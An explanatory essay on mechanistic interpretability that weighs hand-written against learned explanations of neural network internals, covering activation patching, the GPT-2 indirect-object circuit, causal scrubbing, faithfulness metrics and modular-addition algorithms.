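# Learned and hand-written explanations of neural network internals, and how far to trust each

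## What counts as an explanation of a network, and who produces it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers choose a training procedure, gradient descent, which changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit a body of data, so nobody writes the resulting program by hand. Someone with a copy of the network can read every weight and repeat every calculation exactly without knowing why it gave one answer and not another. Interpretability is the study of that question, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for answers in the calculations between input and output.

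Explanations of a network's internals can be written or learned. To write one, a person, or recently an AI system acting as analyst, names the parts of the network that matter and states what each does. To get a learned one, researchers train, for instance, a classifier or a dictionary of patterns on the network's internals and read the explanation from it. The written kind is older. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the field from researchers who inspected neurons one at a time to the sparse dictionaries that, by mid-2024, extracted features from models with billions of parameters.

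### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, its embedding. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every later layer adds something. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. Each block of the network adds to it twice. If h is the stream on arrival, and one leaves out a rescaling step, then

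h′ = h + Attn(h), and h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attn stands for an attention layer, which consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, forms a weighted sum of what it extracts from their vectors, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads' outputs add up, so researchers can study each head separately. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by another matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

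An activation is the vector the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. In the residual stream of a large model, this vector may have tens of thousands of entries.

### Features as directions

Researchers usually describe the contents of an activation in terms of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that "feature" sometimes refers to a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, and sometimes to the thing inside the network that represents that property. Philosophers call these the content and the vehicle of a representation, and an explanation can get either one wrong.

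The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations. An activation x is then a sum, x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, in which each vector a is the direction of one feature and each number z is the strength of that feature in the input. One argument for the hypothesis is that a neuron in the next layer can pick out such a feature in a single step. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often confuse: that activations are sums of this form, and that one can recover each z by taking the dot product of x with some fixed vector. They prove that the second claim is more demanding. Experiments offer some support for the hypothesis, since simple linear classifiers find many properties in activations, and adding a direction to an activation often changes behaviour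 as expected. But *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) lists cases that fit the hypothesis less well, including integers that lie along a helix and cities whose activations encode map coordinates. Doubling a coordinate gives a different place, not more of the same feature. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

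According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The features then interfere with each other, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Garg and colleagues showed that if at most k out of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to recover them all by dot products, and nearly that many are necessary. Superposition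 would account for the many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and it is the main reason for training dictionaries to find directions that no single neuron matches. It remains a hypothesis in large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons respond to unrelated things even though the features do not outnumber the neurons.

### Ablation, patching and a worked example

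A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers test such a claim by intervening on the network. In ablation, they replace a component's activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and check how the network's behaviour changes. This method is crude because it removes everything the activation carried. Activation patching is more precise because it replaces the activation with one from a run on a different input.

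The standard illustration comes from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations also reflect that the sentence is in English and is about a location, and ablation could disrupt any of this information. So the experimenter picks a second prompt that differs only in the landmark.

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
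2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one MLP layer with the saved output of the same layer.
3. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the two ordinary runs.
4. Repeat for every other layer.

Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 in the ordinary Colosseum run and trails by 4 in the Louvre run. If patching a layer cuts the lead to 1, the patch has moved the answer three eighths of the way from the Colosseum result to the Louvre result, so the layer has something to do with the landmark. If the experimenter had used an Italian sentence about the Colosseum instead of the Louvre prompt, the same procedure would have located where the model handles language.

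A null result is harder to interpret, because a component can matter even when patching it leaves the output unchanged. The rule in *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, is therefore too simple when it says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that needs correct input from both A and B. Copying a correct activation into A alone, in a run where everything else is corrupted, has no effect even though A is essential, but corrupting A in an otherwise correct run does change the output. If C needs only one of the two inputs, corrupting A has no effect because B suffices, but copying a correct activation into A does. Some real models have similar redundancy, with backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual one, and in one study the takeover made up for about 70% of the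 loss. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also reports that different choices of metric and corruption method can lead to different conclusions.

Even a clear positive result supports less than people tend to claim. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. The Louvre patch may show that a layer is relevant to the landmark, but that doesn't establish whether the layer looks up the city or merely passes on what an earlier layer looked up. To establish that, a researcher has to state the supposed operation and derive which later quantities should change under a given intervention and which should stay the same.

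### Matching outputs and describing the computation

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for when a description of a network counts as mechanistic. One proposal, summarised in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), has four conditions: the explanation must concern the network itself and not the system around it, refer to real entities inside it, give a step-by-step causal chain, and yield falsifiable predictions. The proposal relies on a distinction between two kinds of faithfulness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer also match the network's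 own. From here on, "faithfulness" alone means explanatory faithfulness.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's internals determine a single ideal explanation, which researchers try to recover. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide up a network, since biologists study both cells and organs without asking which is the real level. These positions are closer than they seem, because descriptions at different levels can all be true. Rival explanations at the same level are a harder problem.

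Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network was trained on XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and was small enough for them to enumerate every circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent readings as logic gates per circuit. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 perfect matches under intervention, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict one another, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, up to four, so large models that perform many tasks may have fewer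 competing explanations, though nobody has shown this.

### From manual to learned

Explanations range from fully manual to fully learned, and at each point a person decides some things and an optimiser decides others.

At the manual end, a person writes down the weights without using optimisation. For example, two neurons can compute an absolute value as y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which a reader can confirm by trying a positive and a negative x. The person must still show that a trained network does the same thing.

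More commonly, a researcher proposes a circuit or an algorithm and tests it by patching. The researcher chooses the prompts, the metric, the size of the parts and the effect below which a part no longer counts. Such an explanation can also be partly learned without being described that way. If the researcher starts from an algorithm and uses gradient descent to search for where the network implements it, the algorithm is hand-written but its location is learned.

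The optimiser sets the directions in a trained dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder. People choose the dictionary's size, the training text and the penalty that keeps most entries inactive. Afterwards, they or a language model label each entry from the inputs that activate it. *Circuit Tracing* goes further by replacing parts of the network with a trained substitute, and the researchers then follow the computation in that substitute.

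The verbalizer, a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in words, is at the learned end. Training determines even the wording of the description. People choose only the training examples and which activation to ask about.

### Four questions for any method

How expressive is the method, meaning how wide a range of functions could it fit, regardless of what the network computes? Did the network perform the computation that the explanation attributes to it, or did the explainer? Can a reader check the result by hand, does it take a specialist with access to the weights, or can only a machine do it? How has the method failed in cases where people believed an explanation that later proved wrong?

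A close match between an explanation's outputs and a network's does not show whether the explanation describes the network's method or solves the task in its own way. For example, a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 possible inputs, and someone could record its answer to each in a table and offer the table as an explanation. The table agrees with the network on every input, so no further comparison of outputs can count against it. It would agree just as well whether the network carried digits or had memorised the sums. When there are too many inputs to list, a tester can hold some back and catch a bare table, which has no entries for them. A flexible trained explainer is harder to catch because it may learn to add by itself and get the held-back sums right, regardless of how the network adds.

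Comparing intermediate steps narrows the gap but does not close it. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates a single layer, on a layer that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate. It recovered the two-ReLU solution above. But when one input, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder grew a unit that responded to that input and produced its answer, in effect one row of a lookup table. The layer itself gives that input no special treatment. The training favoured memorising it because active units were penalised and one unit could replace three. Olah calls the result preliminary, and it does not show how often this happens in real models.

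The random-network control is an easy way to detect an explainer that does the computation itself. It applies the same method to a network with the same architecture but random, untrained weights, where success cannot reflect anything the network learned. The lookup table fails this control because it fits a random network as perfectly as a trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In the 2025 paper's example, a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a randomly initialised language model. Twenty random copies are enough for a test at the usual 5% level.

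Some methods pass the control of being run on an untrained network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in three untrained models and found no coherent ones, though in one of the models 11 of 175 candidates still cleared the detection threshold. Other methods do worse. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that several common scores for sparse autoencoders do not always separate trained networks from random ones. When a method fails the control, a high score is not evidence of learned computation. The explanation of the trained network may still be correct, because a random network preserves some of the structure of its input and the method may be describing that structure accurately. Passing the control does not prove an explanation correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the control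 necessary but not sufficient for methods that credit an output to parts of the input. The same holds for circuits, since a method can respond to what a network learned and still return one arbitrary circuit out of 85.

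## Circuits described by hand in image and language models

When many circuits fit a network equally well, a researcher would have good reason to believe in one if its description alone were enough to rebuild the computation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) attempted this in *Curve Circuits* for a handful of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

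InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which each neuron applies one small grid of weights at every location in the image. Ten neurons in an early layer respond to curves, each to its own range of orientations. The article *Curve Detectors* presents them as only slightly more complex than the edge detectors that most researchers already accepted. Curves are easy to draw, so an experimenter can vary their orientation and radius and record how each neuron responds.

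Neurons in the first layer act as Gabor filters, which respond to a short edge or stripe at a particular angle. Neurons in later layers combine these into lines, and then combine lines and rough early curves into curves. Any short piece of a curve is nearly straight, so a curve neuron has positive weights from line neurons whose angle matches the curve's tangent at each point. Curve neurons for other orientations have almost the same weights, rotated, so someone who understands one of them also understands the rest. This reduces the work by a factor of about 50.

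Olah, one of the team, then wrote a small program that set the weights of an empty network according to this recipe, without consulting the trained weights. The resulting network had about 50,000 parameters. On synthetic curves of many radii and orientations, the hand-built neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) takes the resemblance between the artificial and trained neurons' responses as evidence that the explanation reflects how the network is organised. It is good evidence because nobody fitted the artificial weights to the trained neurons' responses, and fitting could have produced a match by some other mechanism. Still, different weights can produce similar responses. The artificial detectors also handled colours and textures less well, so the recipe leaves out part of what the trained weights do. A match on drawn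 curves does not show how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs if the artificial detectors replaced its own.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes the same construction, curve features built from line features, in a transformer trained on images, despite its very different architecture. Later work gives less support to the choice of single neurons as the parts. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) used a learned dictionary whose entries are blocks of several directions, and a single block covered every orientation of curve, while the neurons cover orientation coarsely, with gaps. If this is right, the ten neurons sample one continuous variable, and a list of ten separate features describes it rather badly.

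### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a behaviour of GPT-2 small from input to output. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model had to supply the indirect object, "Mary". The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects.

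Their main metric was the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". It averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. That percentage overstates how well the model does the task, since the correct name received an average probability of 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy at roughly 80%. Anything that raises both names' scores equally cancels out of the metric, so the circuit can explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" but not why it predicts a name at all.

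A simple algorithm could solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, implement this algorithm. Each head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and copies information, called the value, from positions where the two match.

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads obtain the same information by a detour. Previous token heads have already copied "John" to the following word, "went", and the induction heads look for a word that came after "John".
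2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S is for subject) attend to the second "John", pick up the recorded position and add it to the queries of the name mover heads. This steers the name movers away from "John".
3. The name mover heads, also at "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two other classes of attention heads fit the algorithm less well. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps because being less confident reduces the model's loss when it is wrong. Backup name mover heads normally do little to raise a name's score.

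Wang and colleagues traced the path backwards with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names and no repetition to identify the indirect object. They first patched only the direct route from each head to the logits. Patching three late heads, the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching two others raised it. They then looked for the heads that affect the name movers' queries, and repeated this step back to the input.

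They also tested the labels they gave the heads. To see whether a name mover copies names in general, they used its weights to calculate what it would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the duplicate token and induction heads, they substituted outputs from sentences with the names in other positions. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping the positions caused less than 8% of that drop. The heads therefore pass on the position of the first "John" and hardly anything about which name it is. Results like this support a causal role, in Hu and colleagues' sense, not only relevance.

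### Three scores and the backup heads

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by replacing the activation of each head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. M denotes the model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference.

Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which was 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Since this score compares only outputs, it measures behavioural faithfulness. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where C∖K is the circuit without K. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but when they searched for bad cases, they found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly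 as large as the original logit difference. Minimality requires each head to matter in some setting. For every head, they found a set K such that removing the head after removing K changed F by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

A naive circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1, so on outputs alone the less complete account looks at least as good. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, but the search for bad cases found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

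The backup heads seriously complicate ablation evidence. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the backups took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. A researcher who relied on that experiment would wrongly conclude that the heads which normally write the answer hardly matter. Path patching had avoided this mistake because it measured a head's direct contribution without letting later heads react. The backups were already active before the ablation, and not all of them acted like name movers. Of the eight that Wang and colleagues examined, four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the subject.

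They guessed that the model learned to compensate because its training included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) suggests another possibility, that some apparent repair comes from components that were already active and pushing the other way. In experiments on neurons that respond to truth and falsehood, one neuron had an effect of −2.86 on true statements in the intact model. As the ablation of other components grew stronger, the effect rose to −0.50 and then to +2.93, while control neurons barely changed. It is unclear whether GPT-2's backup heads work this way, but whether a component looks like a backup may depend more on the strength of the ablation than on what the component normally does.

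The circuit also describes only the attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers untouched throughout. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore relies on MLP calculations that it does not describe.

If the model finds the answer by discarding duplicated names, as the account holds, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing about the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the account had not covered.

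### Causal scrubbing

Each of Wang and colleagues' experiments tested either one part of the explanation or the whole set of heads. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests all the claims in an explanation together and returns a single number. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram and states which part of the network corresponds to each step. The method then makes every substitution that should be harmless if the diagram is right.

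Redwood Research's own example is a network that receives three numbers and a label. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D reports whether either check succeeded. Component C and the third number are irrelevant. The test goes as follows:

1. Draw an input at random, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its label for scoring.
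2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each component with a stated role, draw another input that gives the same answer for that role. A may receive (8, 0, 4), since 8 also exceeds 3.
3. Repeat this inside each component, so that everything feeding into A comes from inputs that agree on what the hypothesis says A needs. A component that feeds several others gets separate inputs along each route.
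4. Give the irrelevant components the activations from an unrelated random input.
5. Calculate the output and its loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. Repeat many times and average.

If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay about the same. Redwood Research uses activations from real inputs because zeros and averages can push the network into states it never normally enters. Swapping in the activation from another input keeps the usual range of values and removes only their connection to the current input. The method can require a lot of compute because the number of routes can grow exponentially with depth.

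Redwood Research applied the method to a three-layer transformer that judges whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. The proposed algorithm has two checks. The string must contain as many opening brackets as closing ones, and opening brackets must never outnumber closing ones when the string is read from the right. The string ")(" passes the first check but fails the second. Two heads supposedly perform the first check and a third head performs the second. The results use a scale on which 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss with the answers shuffled.

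| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts; a third runs the right-to-left check | 88% |
| The same, but the two heads also check that the first bracket opens | 93% |
| Second row, plus where those two heads get their information | 88% |
| Second row, plus how the third head combines information from each position | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

More detailed hypotheses permit more substitutions, and small errors in them add up. The explanation in the first row is partly wrong, since the two heads do more than compare counts. It still scored 88% because the simpler check and the true one agree on most strings, so exchanging activations did little damage. The support for the third row is also weaker than it looks. Under that hypothesis, an early head supplies the bracket count, but when the researchers replaced that head's output with one from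 a random string, the hypothesis still recovered 84%.

The test itself causes other problems. An early version of the claim about the third head recovered 77%. When the researchers drew different parts of the head's input from separate strings, the score rose to 84%, although the claim was no truer. Mixing the strings had obscured signals the head would otherwise have picked up. Later work with the same method found false positives, in which a wrong hypothesis makes the network better on some inputs and worse on others, and the changes cancel out in the average.

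The scale also makes high scores easy to get. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and a program that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.573. That would score about 87% on Redwood Research's scale, well above the 72% for the full hypothesis, whose loss was 1.22. The researchers later acknowledged that they should have included this comparison. They argued that the altered network stays very confident, so its errors add a lot to the loss, and that recalibrating its predictions would help a good deal. That's plausible, but it means that the 72% can't be read as the share of the network that somebody understands.

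The researchers also studied a two-layer language model made up only of attention layers. Its induction heads predict B after a sequence such as A B … A. In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and a head in the second layer attends to a token marked A. The simple version assumes that the queries and values come straight from the token embeddings and only the keys depend on the first layer. It recovered 35% of the loss on text where induction was likely to help. When they also let information travel through pathways that the simple version leaves out, the figure rose to 86%.

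One of the researchers wrote a few months later that they had been wrong to think they knew what such percentages meant. Buck Shlegeris, also a member of the team and possibly the same person, later described the results on the indirect object circuit as mediocre and doubted that anybody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Redwood Research gave up interpretability for a time because of this work. Another reader worried that causal scrubbing is too strict a test of what counts as a circuit. That objection seems fair for an account meant to point out the main components, but it is less persuasive for an account presented as the algorithm.

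### When the score depends on the ablation

Ordinary circuit scores are easier to calculate but depend on the details of the experiment. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in any such test: the size of the parts, whether to alter whole components or single connections, what to put in their place, which token positions to alter, whether to destroy the right signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven well-known papers and found that no two used the same combination.

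Wang and colleagues described the indirect object circuit as a set of connections between attention heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Even with every head outside the circuit ablated, the heads inside it can still pass information along connections that are not part of the explanation. Ablating individual connections blocks those routes too, so it is a stricter test of the explanation. Miller and colleagues found that scores for this circuit and two other published circuits were highly sensitive to such changes in the ablation method.

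The choice of replacement values also matters, because replacing an activation with an average removes only information that varies across the sentences averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information that one name is repeated. If they had averaged over the original sentences, which all repeat a name, that information would have remained, and the circuit could have used it without computing it. The dataset used for the average therefore partly determines what the circuit has to compute.

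The test is only partly to blame for these problems. A score can correctly measure something narrow, such as whether the circuit's heads suffice when the rest of the network supplies average values. The researcher makes the error by then claiming that the circuit is how the model performs the task. The test is at fault when the diagram shows connections but the experiment tests only heads, and repeating the experiment on connections would fix this.

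### When the task has more than one mechanism

The dataset can also give the false impression that there is a single mechanism to find. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. For example, they changed the indirect object task to use three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and checked whether it worked on the others. An automatic method chose the circuits by ranking connections by their estimated effect, so the results are direct evidence about the choice of dataset but only indirect evidence about circuits found by hand.

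Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants across three models, in one direction only for 86, and in neither for 7. For the indirect object task, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. None of that task's seven pairs transferred both ways in GPT-2 small, the model that Wang and colleagues studied. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task, where 1 matches the full model, but 0.27 when the question concerned the eighth object. However, all nine pairs for completing repeated sequences transferred in both directions.

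Failure to transfer does not prove that the mechanisms differ, because a network can have many adequate circuits, as the XOR network did, and an automatic search may return different ones for slightly different data. The overlap between circuits only modestly supports the view that the mechanisms differ. Pairs that failed to transfer in both directions shared a median of 45% of their combined connections, compared with 54% for pairs that transferred both ways.

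A second experiment by Rai and colleagues is more troubling, because a researcher could not have learned from the scores that a circuit combined two mechanisms. They mixed arithmetic questions with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit for the mixture. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic, equal to the arithmetic circuit, and 0.70 on the box questions, compared with 0.60 for the box circuit. It shared about 15% of its connections with only the arithmetic circuit and 55% with only the box circuit.

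Here the person gave a set of prompts one name and wrongly expected one mechanism behind them. The test doesn't catch this mistake because it averages over all the prompts. Separate scores for each kind of prompt would reveal uneven performance, but not a circuit that mixes several mechanisms and does well on every kind.

### The explainer's freedom

A written explanation can be flexible even without the adjustable weights of a trained one, because its writer can choose the task, the prompts, the metric and the interpretation, often after seeing which combinations look good. Miller and colleagues describe six choices, and their example options alone combine into 384 possible tests. Some of these make little sense, but the total does not include the choice of metric or prompts. A researcher who tries several and reports the best has fitted the explanation to the data much as an optimiser would,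 but more slowly and without a record of the attempts. If gradient descent selected the components, an optimiser would make some of these decisions, but a person would still choose the task and the metric.

The writer of an explanation has less freedom when it has to produce something that wasn't used in building it. Olah's program had to produce weights that gave the right responses, and the explanation based on duplicated names had to predict which extra sentence would make GPT-2 answer wrongly. A proof that derives a network's accuracy from an explanation is stricter still, because it has to cover every input in its stated range, including those nobody tested.

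## Hand-written algorithms for small networks and the proofs that check them

Researchers have written proofs of this kind for small networks that learn a single mathematical task. Three teams that studied the same task gave three different accounts of how networks solve it, even though such networks should be easy to explain, since the right answers are known and a computer can try every input.

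### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these early on but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it got nearly all the other pairs right, a delay that researchers call grokking.

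According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns the numbers into angles and adds the angles:

1. The embedding converts a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. It does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of 2πk(a+b)/p, using identities such as cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score, which is a weighted version of this sum over the frequencies:

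score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

The cosine equals 1 when a+b−c is a multiple of p and is smaller otherwise, so the right answer gets the highest score. For example, if p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9. Dividing 9 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, so c = 2 gets the highest score.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
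| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, 2 scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Adding k = 2 increases the difference to 1.60. When p is 113, a single frequency gives a difference of only about 0.0015, which is presumably why the network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

Nanda and colleagues fitted one coefficient for each of the five frequencies, and the resulting formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores. Five coefficients are too few to encode that many scores separately, so this match is much stronger evidence than a match by a flexible explainer would be. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss fell, so the missing 5% was probably noise. They also tested the MLP activations, where the algorithm needs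 only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing them made the network perform worse than guessing.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that a small change to a network can lead it to learn a different algorithm. In its experiments, which used p = 59, networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the algorithm above, which the paper calls the clock. Networks whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally learned another, which the paper calls the pizza.

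The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on a+b, and the MLP layer works out which line it is. The score at each frequency is

|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

The clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. But the extra factor at the front of the pizza's formula makes its score depend on how far apart a and b are. With p = 7 and k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3. The pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle and their average is close to the centre. Networks use several circles, which compensates for this. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle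 and all of them with six.

With a single circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The clock formula's figure is high, even though the network doesn't use that algorithm, because the two formulas share a factor. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula could have mistaken it for a mostly correct explanation with some noise.

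Many networks fit neither account. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the rest largely unexplained.

Whether the clock and pizza algorithms count as different also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

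The choice of coordinates can hide an algorithm. Small transformers also learn to multiply modulo p, and earlier analysts found so many frequencies in these networks that multiplication seemed to need a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that those analysts had used a Fourier transform suited to addition. Relabelling each number by its logarithm turns multiplication into addition of exponents, and only a few frequencies remain. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

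### Checking the steps together

Nanda and colleagues mostly tested the steps of their algorithm one at a time. Each step could be nearly right while the errors add up over the whole. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, therefore ask a researcher to write the explanation as a program with one step for each stage of the network, together with a translation from activations to the program's values and back. They propose four axioms:

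- If the network and the program both run from the input to a given stage, their values agree there.
- If one step of the program starts from the network's own values, its result agrees with the network's next values.
- If the program replaces all stages up to a given point, the network's final output stays the same.
- If the program replaces a single stage, the final output stays the same.

Each axiom must hold with probability at least 1 − ε. The researcher estimates this probability from a sample of inputs, so the result is not a proof. The first two axioms compare intermediate values directly, whereas causal scrubbing compares only outputs.

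The clock algorithm passed all four axioms with an ε of 0.000335, which corresponds to no failures in the sample. This result depended on how Palumbo and colleagues compared states at the middle step, where they treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they instead compared the values rounded to one decimal place, the first two axioms failed completely, with an ε of 1. So the algorithm captures the distinctions that affect the answer but doesn't predict the exact activations. The test of this hand-written algorithm also had a learned part, a linear map, fitted to data, that translated between activations and the program's values.

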